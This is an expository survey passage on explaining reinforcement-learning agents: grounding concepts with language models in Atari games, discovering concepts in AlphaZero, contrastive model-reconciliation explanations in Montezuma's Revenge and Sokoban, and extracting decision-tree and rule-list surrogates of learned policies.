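Engineers can now avoid asking users for labels by having a language model supply a first definition. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents in the Atari games Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing. The agents follow rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". In Kangaroo, "left of a ladder" should mean on the same platform as the ladder, but in Seaquest the player can be left of a diver at any depth, so programmers used to write a separate definition for each game.

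GRAIL begins with a short function, written by a language model, that takes the distance between two objects across and down the screen. It returns a number from 0 to 1 for how far "left of" applies. A small neural network then learns its own version of the function during play. Training minimises

L = L_play + (1 − γ · t/T) · c · L_align

where L_play is lower when the agent plays better, and L_align measures how far the learned function departs from the language model's function over a 49 by 49 grid of positions. The constant c sets the strength of the pull towards the language model's definition, and t counts training steps up to a total of T. With γ = 1, the pull fades to nothing by the end of training. Without any pull, the learned functions for "left" and "right" could swap places, since the reward depends only on what the agent does.

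Shindo and colleagues first trained the concepts in simplified games without enemies, keeping the rule weights fixed. In Kangaroo, an agent with definitions by human experts scored 3,683, and GRAIL scored 3,625 or 3,540, depending on which language model wrote the initial definitions. Agents that used the language models' definitions unchanged scored only 910 and 1,112, and an agent that learned the concepts from reward alone scored 1,280. The agent therefore needed both the initial definitions and the training to score well in Kangaroo. In Seaquest, the initial definitions made little difference. The agent that learned from reward alone scored 953, and GRAIL scored 981 and 874.

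A good score doesn't guarantee that the words still mean what people think. In Kangaroo, performance improved as the learned concepts moved away from the language model's definitions. Some of that movement was sensible, and the best version of "left of ladder" followed the shape of the platforms. But in some runs "left of ladder" also applied next to a ladder on a different platform, and "on ladder" leaned towards the top platform even for ladders lower down. Shindo and colleagues suspect that the large reward for reaching the top caused this. Agents with these distorted concepts could still score reasonably well, so someone reading their rules would have no warning that the meanings had changed. GRAIL allows the reward to override a word's meaning, whereas PRESCA takes the meaning from the user's labels.

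Results were mixed in the full games, with enemies restored. In Kangaroo, one version of GRAIL had the highest score, 8,155, but reached the top of the screen only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for the agent with expert definitions. In Seaquest, the agent with expert definitions had the highest score but completed no rescues, while GRAIL completed about one per game. Shindo and colleagues judged the concepts by inspecting maps of where each one applied, and did not test whether players would agree. They also automated only part of the work. The list of concepts, the rules and the objects' positions all came from outside the training process. A language model wrote the rules, and OCAtari read the positions from the console's memory.

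### When people lack the word

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be predicted accurately from its network's activations. AlphaZero also plays better than any human, so it may have concepts that no human has, and no one could label examples of those.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, took the labels from AlphaZero's own preferences. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along its preferred continuation, z⁺, with those along a worse one, z⁻, and looked for an arrow v that satisfies

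v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Many arrows can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size. This sets most entries to zero and keeps the concept simple.

To find which of these arrows were useful for teaching, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions. They trained the weaker version on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested it on new ones. It learned more from the illustrative positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the arrows.

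They then checked for novelty by measuring how well they could reconstruct each arrow from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, in games between grandmasters. They dropped the 27.1 per cent of remaining concepts that did not consistently fit AlphaZero's games better than the grandmasters' games. Fewer than 2 per cent of candidates passed both stages. The novelty check compares a concept with what people have played, so it could pass an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use.

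Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the test on people. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
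|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Of the 13 concepts, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square in front of the king's position. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

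Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Puzzles vary in difficulty, and there were so few that a handful of easier ones could account for part of the gain. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for odd moves. The weaker program practised on random positions as a comparison, but no grandmaster did, so we can't tell whether the grandmasters learned a particular concept or got used to AlphaZero's style. The study also doesn't show that the arrows cause AlphaZero's choices. Schut and colleagues say that concept-based methods are known to have difficulty establishing causal links and can give inconsistent results with different sets of examples.

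The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without names for them. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses and improving the placement of one's own pieces, but that description would also fit much of ordinary chess. They point out that any description in existing words will resemble existing ideas, so a new concept may need a new term. Until players agree on a term and on which positions it covers, a coach can show the idea to a student but can't ask for it by name.

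## How can one decision be explained with a partial symbolic model?

Once a person and a system share a vocabulary, the system can use it to answer a question about a single decision, such as why the agent in Montezuma's Revenge did not walk left. Sreedharan and colleagues have the system learn only the part of a symbolic model that answers the question, because a model of the whole game would take a long time to build and most of it would be irrelevant. They describe this as a special case of an older approach that treats explanation as correcting a person's beliefs.

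### Explanation as a correction

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) considers a planning program and a person watching it who have different models of the same task. The program picks the plan with the lowest total cost in its own model, which lists the starting facts, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and costs of the actions. The plan looks wasteful in the person's model. An explanation is a set of changes that bring the person's model closer to the program's. It is complete when the plan also has the lowest total cost in the person's updated model.

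In one example, a robot called Fetch can topple over if it moves with its arm stretched out and its torso raised. To carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person thinks the tucking is unnecessary because she doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The shortest complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm.

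Mentioning only the lowered torso would make matters worse, because the person doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso and would conclude that the robot's plan fails. She would reach the same conclusion if she got the shortest explanation and later heard about the torso. A longer explanation that also mentions the effect of tucking would still hold after she heard about the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call this property monotonicity, and they note that it often conflicts with brevity.

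This approach requires the robot to know what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the person's model is available in the same formal language as the robot's, and that the person plans as well as the program does. Several explanations may also be equally short, and according to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value some of these formally equivalent explanations more than others.

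Sreedharan and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the person's model as empty. The system then doesn't need an estimate of what the person believes, but it can't fit the explanation to a particular misunderstanding, because the foil is its only information about her beliefs. A person who suggests walking left gets the same explanation whether she thinks skulls are harmless or thinks the character is carrying a sword.

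### A symbolic model of part of a task

Sreedharan and colleagues require only that a program can sample from the agent's own model, by trying an action in a state and recording the result. They write T(s, a) for the state that follows action a in state s, with ⊥ standing for failure, and C(s, a) for the cost. A plan is better than a foil if the foil fails, doesn't reach the goal or costs more. If the foil turns out to be at least as good, the system can adopt it.

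The symbolic model only has to be right in a chosen set of states, Ŝ. Write K(s) for the set of concepts that are true in state s, and a′ for the symbolic version of action a. The symbolic model is a local symbolic approximation of the agent's model if, for every state s in Ŝ and every action a,

a′(K(s)) = K(T(s, a))

and the symbolic cost of a′ given K(s) equals C(s, a). The symbolic goal consists of the concepts that all goal states in Ŝ share. The equation means that translating a state into concepts and then applying the symbolic action gives the same result as acting first and translating afterwards. An action that fails in one model must also fail in the other.

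Sreedharan and colleagues prove that such a model exists for any finite set of states and actions, but their proof introduces a separate concept for every state. A precondition such as "not in state 4,017" would satisfy the definition but would not help a person understand the decision. The proof therefore doesn't show whether a person's own vocabulary is enough, so the system has to check for each question.

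The choice of Ŝ also affects the explanation. For example, Sreedharan and Kambhampati point out that the character can't get a sword in the first room, so if the program samples only from that room, the exception for having a sword disappears and the precondition for walking left becomes just "not next to the skull". This answer is simpler and is true in the room the person asked about, but she would be wrong to apply it in later rooms. Ideally, the explanation should come with a statement of where it holds.

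Preconditions in this method are lists of facts that must all be true. To handle an "or", the system adds a compound concept, such as "not next to a skull or has a sword", and treats it as a single fact. It can compute compound concepts from its existing classifiers, so users don't have to label anything more.

### Finding the missing precondition

When the foil fails, the system finds the first action that failed and the state it failed in. Any concept that was true in that state can't be the missing precondition, so the system lists the concepts that were false. It then samples nearby states by taking random walks from states along the plan and the foil. Whenever the action works in a sampled state, the system crosses out every listed concept that is false there, because the action evidently doesn't require it.

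Suppose walking left fails beside the skull when three concepts are false: "skull not on left", "holding the key" and "on the top platform". The system samples a state in which the character walks left along the top platform without the key, so it rules out "holding the key". It then samples one in which he walks left along the floor with the skull behind him, which rules out "on the top platform". That leaves "skull not on left" as the explanation.

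If nobody had supplied "skull not on left", the two samples would have emptied the list, showing that the vocabulary was insufficient. The group's book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes how the system could then ask the user for a new concept. It shows her the state where the action failed beside a state where it worked, and asks for a concept that is absent from the first and present in the second. It then shows her more states where the action worked. If she finds one that lacks the concept, she has to suggest a different concept. Choosing pairs of states that look alike makes the difference easier to spot.

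The signal can also fail to appear when it should. If the samples never include the floor on the far side of the skull, "on the top platform" might not be ruled out, because every successful walk to the left happened there. The system would then give a wrong explanation instead of prompting for a new word. More samples reduce this risk, but no number of samples can distinguish two concepts that are always true together.

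The system could instead learn a complete set of preconditions and effects for every action and use it for all later questions, an option that *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* also describes. This takes a lot of work when there are many actions, but it might be worthwhile for anyone who expects many questions about the same task.

### Putting a lower bound on cost

A foil may reach the goal and still be a bad idea. To explain why, the system gives a lower bound on what an action costs when certain concepts hold:

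Cₘᵢₙ({c₁, …, cₖ}, a) = the lowest cost of a in any state where c₁, …, cₖ are all true

An explanation gives lower bounds on the cost of each step of the foil that together exceed the cost of the plan. For the attack on the skull, the bound on one action is 500, which alone exceeds the plan's total cost of 20.

The search is easier to follow in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. Sreedharan and colleagues made a version with a switch. Each push costs 10 while the switch is off, and every other action costs 1. Suppose the plan turns on the switch and takes 12 steps, for a cost of 12, while the foil skips the switch and takes 8 steps, 3 of them pushes. The foil costs 5 + 3 × 10 = 35. For each step of the foil, the program first tries the concepts that are true at that point one at a time, and estimates the lowest cost the action can have when each concept is true.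 For a push, "wall on the left" gives a bound of 1, because some pushes beside a wall happen with the switch on. "Switch off" gives 10. With "switch off" attached to the three pushes, the bounds for the foil's steps add up to 35, more than the plan's cost of 12, so the search ends.

If single concepts don't raise the total above the cost of the plan, the program tries pairs, then larger sets. If even the largest sets fail, it reports that the vocabulary is insufficient. The program chooses concepts for each step separately, so it may use more than necessary. Sreedharan and colleagues found this approach good enough for their tests.

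Sampling biases the estimate upward, because the program takes the lowest cost it has observed and the true minimum could be lower. "Attacking costs at least 500" is false if some way of attacking the skull that the program never sampled costs less. The error always makes the foil look worse than it is, which is awkward because the explanation is meant to refute the user's suggestion.

### How confident should the system be?

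Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from a user's own concepts can easily reinforce the user's existing biases about the task. They therefore attach a probability to each explanation.

Suppose the classifiers are perfect and the concepts are independent of one another. Let r be the probability, before any sampling, that concept c is a precondition of the action, and let p be the share of all states in which c is true. The system samples a state where the action works and finds that c is true there. If c is a precondition, it had to be true, so the probability of this observation is 1. If c is not a precondition, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that it is as common in these states as anywhere else, so the probability is p. Bayes' rule then gives

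P(c is a precondition, given the observation) = r / (r + p(1 − r))

The corresponding odds, meaning the probability that c is a precondition divided by the probability that it isn't, follow a simpler rule:

new odds = old odds × 1/p

After n such states, the odds have grown by a factor of 1/pⁿ. If the system starts with r = 0.5, the odds start at 1 and its confidence becomes 1/(1 + pⁿ). With p = 0.3 and three states, pⁿ is 0.027 and the confidence is about 0.97. With p = 0.99, the confidence after three states is only about 0.51.

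| Share of states where the concept is true | Confidence after 3 states | After 100 states | After 500 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.974 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 0.508 | 0.732 | 0.993 |
| 0.9995 | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.562 |

A concept that is nearly always true will be true in most states where the action works, whether or not the action requires it. This is why one correct explanation in Montezuma's Revenge reached a confidence of only 0.511. The explanations for the first room are all absences, such as "skull not on left" or "not on rope", which are normally true. The rarest concept in the tests held in 0.05 per cent of sampled states, so its negation held in 99.95 per cent, as in the last row of the table. Sreedharan and colleagues describe 0.511 as the lowest confidence but also give an average of 0.5044 for the three explanations in this room. Both figures can't be right,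 but either is barely better than even odds. Compound concepts have the same problem, because "A or B" is true at least as often as A alone.

The low score of 0.511 understates the evidence for the explanation, because the program had eliminated every other candidate after about 100 samples. The formula evaluates each concept separately and doesn't account for the action having failed for some reason. If the vocabulary is known to be complete, the last remaining candidate must be the missing precondition. Usually nobody knows whether it is complete, so being the only candidate left is good evidence but not proof.

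The search also discards informative samples because it updates its estimates only from states where the action works. For a concept such as "skull not on left", a better test would be to put the skull on the left many times and try walking left each time. A single success would rule out the precondition, and repeated failures would support it far more strongly than another successful move with no skull on the left.

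Real classifiers make mistakes, so a single negative reading shouldn't eliminate a concept. Suppose a classifier misses a concept c in 2 per cent of the states where it is present and wrongly detects it in 2 per cent of the others. If the action works in a state where the classifier reports that c is absent, then either c is not a precondition or the classifier is wrong. If c has p = 0.3, this reading lowers the confidence that c is a precondition from 0.5 to about 0.03. If p = 0.99, the confidence falls only to 0.40, because c is so rarely absent that a classifier error is a plausible explanation. The program drops a candidate only when its probability falls below a cut-off, which Sreedharan and colleagues set at 0.01.

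The calculation for cost bounds is similar. If a share q of all sampled uses of an action cost at least k, then each use that costs at least k when the concept is present multiplies the odds that the bound holds by 1/q. In Sokoban, high-cost pushes are uncommon enough that the odds grow quickly.

Someone still has to decide how much confidence an explanation needs before the user sees it. A threshold of 0.9 would have suppressed the correct explanation about the skull. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest weighing the probability of error against the harm it would do, including the loss of the user's trust. This works only if the confidence figures match how often explanations are right, and a figure of 0.511 for an explanation that remained after all the alternatives had been ruled out gives reason to doubt that they do.

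### What the tests covered

Apart from their user studies, Sreedharan and colleagues ran the search on seven foils, four from two screens of Montezuma's Revenge and three from versions of Sokoban. With the switch off, one version prevents pushing and another penalizes it. The third penalizes pushing from certain pink cells.

| Foil | Concept in the explanation | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|
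| Move right instead of jumping right | not on rope | average of 0.5044 for the first room |
| Walk left over an edge instead of using the ladder | not on left ledge | same average |
| Walk left into the skull | skull not on left | same average |
| Move down instead of waiting for a crab | clear of the crab below | 0.8604 |
| Push without using the switch (two versions) | state of the switch | average of 0.9996 |
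| Push from a pink cell | on pink cell | 0.998 |

The program found the expected concept every time, sampling up to 500 steps per question in Montezuma's Revenge and up to 750 in the Sokoban tests. The classifiers averaged 99.72 per cent accuracy on test cases for Montezuma's Revenge, and 99.46 and 99.34 per cent for the two Sokoban variants. A version of the search that treated every classifier output as correct still sometimes eliminated the correct precondition and ended with an empty list, so it would have prompted the user for a concept it already had. The probabilistic version corrected this error.

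The concepts came from different sources in the two games. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers wrote ten concepts per screen themselves, chosen to cover the failures they planned to ask about. For Sokoban, students who didn't know the research played the game and listed concepts they thought relevant. Six students produced 25 distinct concepts for the version with the switch, and seven produced 38 for the version with pink cells. The researchers kept 18 and 32 of these, then doubled every list by adding negations. The Sokoban results are therefore better evidence that ordinary users can supply the concepts an explanation needs.

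Seven foils can't show how often the method would succeed on questions from real users, especially since the researchers picked all seven. The researchers also don't report removing the correct concept to test directly whether the program detects an insufficient vocabulary. That test matters because users will often leave something out.

Sreedharan and colleagues used Sokoban to check two assumptions behind the confidence figures. The first was that irrelevant concepts are about as common in states where an action is taken as in states generally, and the differences were at most 0.018. The second was that irrelevant concepts don't affect how often an action is expensive, and here the differences reached about 0.11. The researchers didn't test whether the concepts were independent, because they could see that many weren't, as several students had described the same thing in different words.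 The calculations still treated the concepts as independent, so a concept that merely accompanies the true cause can also receive a high confidence.

### The game's reason and the agent's reason

A confidence of 0.9996 is only the probability that, in this task, pushing costs more with the switch off. Concluding that the agent avoided that route because of the cost also requires assuming that it plans soundly with its model.

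The tests didn't examine this assumption. For Sokoban, the researchers produced both the plan and the foil by playing the game themselves, so the explanations didn't concern a trained agent's decision. The method would have given the same answers if a network had chosen the plan for some unrelated reason. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not act according to its own model, and that the explanation could lead people to trust the agent more than it deserves.

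Many trained agents also have no explicit model to sample. A network that maps a screen directly to a joystick action has no separate component that predicts what happens next. Its developers can sample the game's simulator instead, but then the explanation describes the game rather than what the agent has learned about it. For example, "skull not on left" is a correct precondition of walking left, but an agent that has never touched a skull may have no information about it.

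There is a theoretical argument that capable agents must have learned such a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue many different goals, including sequences of up to n sub-goals. Suppose that an agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that anyone who can observe which action the agent picks for each goal can work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

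√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.5 and the agent performs perfectly on sequences of up to 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1. The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Its choice shows which option is more likely to succeed, and many such choices together give a close estimate of the probability.

This result gives little support to explanations of the agent in the skull room. That agent pursues a single goal, whereas the theorem applies only to agents that can be given many. Richens and colleagues also assume that every state is reachable from every other, which is false if touching the skull leads to permanent failure. For agents that optimize only for the next step, they prove that the policy reveals nothing useful about the probabilities. Where the theorem applies, it shows that the policy contains information about the probabilities, but not that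 the network uses this information when deciding to jump.

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) studies the policy more directly. Starting from one action in one state, it searches neighbouring states to find the connected region where the agent still takes that action, and the smallest changes to the state that would change the action. In the skull room, the search would show whether moving or removing the skull stops the agent from jumping. The search is exact, so it doesn't depend on an imitation of the policy. It requires states made up of separate, discrete variables, so it would work more readily on the positions of objects than on raw pixels.

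The result of such a search doesn't show whether jumping was a good idea, since an agent might jump because of the skull and still be wrong to do so. The two methods could work together. As a small step toward this, Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest finding a precondition, then changing that concept in the current state and checking whether the agent chooses a different action. They leave this test as future work. It would identify an agent that jumps out of habit, but it wouldn't show what happens inside the network between the agent seeing the skull and jumping.

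### Chance, hidden facts and unspoken alternatives

All the tests used deterministic games, where an action in a given state always has the same result. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that the method also works for games with random outcomes. The system would simulate the foil many times, pick the worst, best or most likely outcomes, and search for preconditions as before. This seems optimistic for preconditions. If a character survives one collision in twenty, a single lucky run past the skull provides a state where walking left works without the supposed precondition. With perfect classifiers, the search would then reject the correct explanation. A rule about how often an action succeeds would fit such a game better than a rule about when it is possible.

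Some concepts depend on the past, such as "has already visited the top platform". A classifier for these would need the history of states and actions as input. People may also think in larger actions than the agent does. For example, a robot's model might contain only small joint movements, but someone might ask why it didn't pick up a cup. The system would then have to learn which sequences of movements count as picking something up before it could look for preconditions. Sreedharan and colleagues outline these extensions but don't test them.

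The method also requires the user to specify the foil as a sequence of actions. People often just ask "Why did you jump?" without naming an alternative. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) addresses this for agents that already store their beliefs and preferences as symbols. In one example, an agent whose goal is to get coffee fetches its own card. When asked why it didn't get someone else's, it answers that it believed its own card was available and that it preferred to use its own. If the question names no alternative, the program works out which other actions the person could have meant and combines the explanations for all of them. The person doesn't have to specify a foil, but the combined answer can include reasons for rejecting options she never considered.

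### Who corrects whom?

Both the original approach and the version for opaque systems assume that the machine's model is correct. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) makes this explicit for a logic-based version, in which the agent's model is the "ground truth" and an explanation may add facts to the person's beliefs and remove others. The assumption is reasonable for a robot with an accurate model of its own joints, but harder to defend for a system that learned its model from limited experience.

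Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, gives a formal account in which the person can also correct the agent's model or suggest actions for its plan. The account separates what is true from what the agent knows, so it can cover an agent that has false beliefs. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a question such as "Why not walk left?" becomes an extra constraint on the planner, which has to look for a plan that includes walking left. The person can see what her own suggestion would lead to without first accepting the machine's model.

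More recent systems use language models to put the machine's information into words. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a robot whose modules pass information to a language model, which explains failures and suggests how the person could help. The language model correctly explained every failure to locate an object, but only 78.8 per cent of errors in the robot's symbolic facts. Adding a dictionary of unusual terms, such as the name of a kitchen cabinet, raised the second figure to 92.4 per cent. A model that received only camera images did considerably worse. The robot already had symbols, so the language model had to translate them but did not have to discover them. The researchers had not yet tested whether users found the explanations helpful.

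For agents trained by reinforcement learning, *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) gives an initial formulation of model reconciliation that uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on one another. *State2Explanation* (2023) trains a model to match an agent's states and actions with explanations made of concepts. The developers use these explanations to adjust the agent's reward during training and show them to users afterwards. The explanations cover why the chosen action is useful but don't refute a particular foil.

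It is also hard for the person to correct an opaque agent through its explanation. Suppose she reads that walking left requires "skull not on left" and replies that the character has a sword, so the rule doesn't apply. An engineer can add the exception to the symbolic model in seconds, but the agent will keep jumping over the skull because it doesn't use that model to choose its actions. Sreedharan and Kambhampati list this as an open problem, since nobody has a general way to carry a change in the post hoc model back into the system it describes.

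## How can a whole learned policy be rewritten as rules or a program?

If a symbolic model chooses the actions, an engineer can change the system's behavior by correcting that model. A partial model built to answer one question can't fill this role because it covers only a small part of the task. The engineer needs a surrogate for the whole policy, a simpler, readable model trained to imitate the opaque one. Some people keep the network running and read the surrogate to learn what the network does, so they care most about fidelity, or how closely the surrogate matches the network. Others run the surrogate in place of the network and mainly need it to perform well.

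### From one decision to a whole policy

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, builds a surrogate for a single decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. The program makes many altered copies of an input, records the opaque model's output for each copy, and fits a weighted sum of features to the results. It looks for the sum g that minimises

Σ w(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + (complexity of g)

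where f(z) is the opaque model's output for copy z, and w(z) is larger for copies closer to the original input.

Suppose the figure in Montezuma's Revenge stands 10 pixels from the skull, and the network jumps with probability 0.9. LIME might estimate that each extra pixel of distance lowers this probability by 0.05. At 30 pixels, the same linear fit would give a probability of −0.1, which is impossible. The fit describes the network's behaviour only near one state, so it can't replace the whole policy.

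Surrogates for whole models date back to at least 1996, when Craven and Shavlik published TREPAN. It turns a trained network into a decision tree, a series of questions about the input that ends in an answer. TREPAN grows the tree from the top, and when too few training examples reach a branch, it generates new inputs and uses the network's answers to them. It was designed for classifiers, which treat each input separately. In a game, the surrogate's action also determines the next state, so one mistake can lead it into situations where nobody has recorded the network's behaviour.

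### How VIPER extracts a decision tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this problem by training the tree on states that the tree itself reaches. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Run the network and record each state with the action the network takes there.
2. Draw a sample from these records, favouring states where a wrong action is costly, and fit a decision tree to it.
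3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the earlier ones, draw a new sample and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then keep the tree that does best in testing.

The chance of drawing a state s in steps 2 and 4 is proportional to

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the value of following the network's policy from s, and the minimum is the value of the worst available action. Suppose that beside the skull, jumping is worth 100 and walking left is worth 0, while on an empty floor the best action is worth 100 and the worst 98. The weights are 100 and 2, so VIPER is 50 times as likely to draw the state beside the skull. Some networks produce only probabilities of actions, and for these Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability in place of Q.

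One experiment compared VIPER with DAGGER on the Atari game Pong, where the final score runs from −21 to 21 and the network scored a perfect 21. DAGGER is an older method that, like VIPER, collects states from the imitator's own play, but it counts every mistake equally.

| Score reached in Pong | Nodes in the smallest VIPER tree | Nodes in the smallest DAGGER tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
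| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Weighting the states made the trees much smaller, but gaining the last point still required six times as many nodes. A person can follow a single decision from the top of the tree to the bottom, but nobody can take in all 769 nodes at once. The tree also had an easier input than the network, which took images as input. The tree received the position and motion of the ball and paddle, so someone had already done the grounding.

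Harder control tasks need larger trees. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), the extracted tree performs poorly whenever a tree can't approximate the network well. Its method instead trains a tree policy directly on the task, so the tree doesn't have to copy a strategy better suited to a network.

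### Why high agreement can mislead

Suppose a surrogate chooses the same action as the network in 95 per cent of states. If its errors were independent, its chance of matching the network for 100 steps in a row would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Even with 99 per cent agreement, the chance would be only about 37 per cent.

Real errors are rarely independent, and some matter far more than others. If the network's route to the key takes 100 steps and includes one jump over the skull, a surrogate can match 99 of them and still die every time because it walks left at the skull. Another surrogate might differ from the network often, but only in harmless choices, such as which way to face while waiting.

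In an extreme case that Bastani and colleagues constructed, choosing a surrogate by its agreement with the best policy would pick one that earns nothing. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best policy walks left and turns down just before the end to collect a reward of T, the number of steps in the game. The rule "always go left" matches this policy everywhere except at the turn, and earns nothing. The rule "always go right" disagrees with it almost everywhere, but earns T − α at the other end, where α is between 0 and 1. With T = 30 and α = 0.5, these three policies earn 30, 0 and 29.5, respectively.

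The result also depends on which states are used to measure agreement. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) converted trained networks into ordered lists of rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. One task was LunarLander, in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft gently. When the rules were fitted only to states the network had visited, finer rules agreed with the network more often on states held out of training, but the lander kept crashing. Scores stayed between −467 and −240, compared with 221 for the network. Small errors took the lander into states that the training data didn't cover. When training also included states that the rules reached, as in VIPER, the finest rules scored 155.

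Mathematical guarantees based on agreement alone are also weak. Let ε be the share of states in which the surrogate disagrees with the network's preferred action, weighted by how often and how early the network visits them. Let R be the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. Garrido-Merchán proves that the surrogate's return falls short of the network's by at most

2Rε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. In a small task with a key and a locked door, R and γ were both 0.99 and ε was about 0.05, so the bound was about 990. The best possible return in that task was only 0.81, so the bound ruled nothing out.

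A tighter bound adds up how much the disagreements change the return, state by state. For the same surrogates it came to 0.073, exactly the difference in return between them and the network. The surrogates had the higher return because they did at least as well as the network wherever the two disagreed. The calculation needs an exact model of the task and a list of every reachable state, which was feasible with 16,944 states but isn't for most tasks where people want to use a network.

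### Programs that outperform their teachers

In the key task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. Garrido-Merchán recorded the network's preferred action in every reachable state. The program then added rules to a list one at a time, favouring those that covered many states with few mistakes, and ended the list with a default action. A later stage tried adding, reordering and deleting rules, and kept a change only if it raised the return.

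One finished program starts with these rules, and the agent follows the first one that applies:

- If a path to the goal exists, follow it.
- If standing on the key with the door closed and the goal in the other room, pick up the key.
- If a path to the key exists, follow it.
- If next to the door and carrying the key, open the door.

For networks that Garrido-Merchán had trained until they nearly always succeeded, six rules gave the best possible return in all 15 runs, with no edits. For networks whose training he had stopped early, the unedited rules did worse than the network in 10 of 15 runs. After at most two edits, the programs beat the network in every run and reached the best possible return in 14. (The paper's abstract says every run, but the detailed results show one program just short, at 0.8108 instead of 0.8122.)

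These edited programs are good replacements for the network, but they explain it poorly because they agreed with it only about 71 per cent of the time. Someone who read one to learn what the network does would get the wrong action in more than a quarter of the situations the network encounters.

Garrido-Merchán also tested whether such rules work in rooms of a different size, using a similar task called DoorKey. He extracted rules from networks trained on an 8-by-8 grid and ran them unchanged on 6-by-6 and 16-by-16 grids. The rules scored 0.947 and 0.988, about the same as the networks. Decision trees that used exact grid coordinates scored zero on both new sizes, because a test such as "column 5 or higher" means something different in a larger room. Trees that used relations such as "facing the key" transferred as well as the Prolog rules did, so the choice between relations and coordinates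 mattered more than the choice between a tree and a program.

The vocabulary also helped keep the rules short, because a programmer had already solved the navigation problem. The rule "Follow the path to the key" calls a hand-written search that finds the shortest route around walls. No one has identified such a routine in the network.

The rule lists become much longer when the vocabulary contains only thresholds on measurements, such as "the pole leans more than 3 degrees". The table compares DoorKey with two such tasks at the finest thresholds tested. In CartPole, the agent has to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart.

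| Task | Agreement with the network | Number of rules | Network's score | Rules' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8-by-8 grid | 91% | 9 (median) | 0.966 | 0.950 |
| CartPole | over 95% | about 120 | 489.8 | 479.6 |
| LunarLander | about 78% | about 300 | 221 | 155 |

CartPole has four measurements and LunarLander has eight, which helps explain the difference. Threshold rules divide the space of measurements into boxes. If the network switches actions along a slanted boundary, the boxes can only approximate it in steps. Garrido-Merchán proves that halving the error requires twice as many thresholds per measurement, which multiplies the number of boxes along the boundary by 2^(d − 1), where d is the number of measurements. The factor is 8 for CartPole and 128 for LunarLander. Real policies may have simpler boundaries, but a surrogate for a policy with a complicated boundary has to be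 either less accurate or longer.

On CartPole, VIPER's decision trees scored about 76 points more on average than rule lists across the levels of detail tested. Some of the rule lists' loss in performance therefore came from their format rather than from making the policy readable.

### Rules learned from recordings

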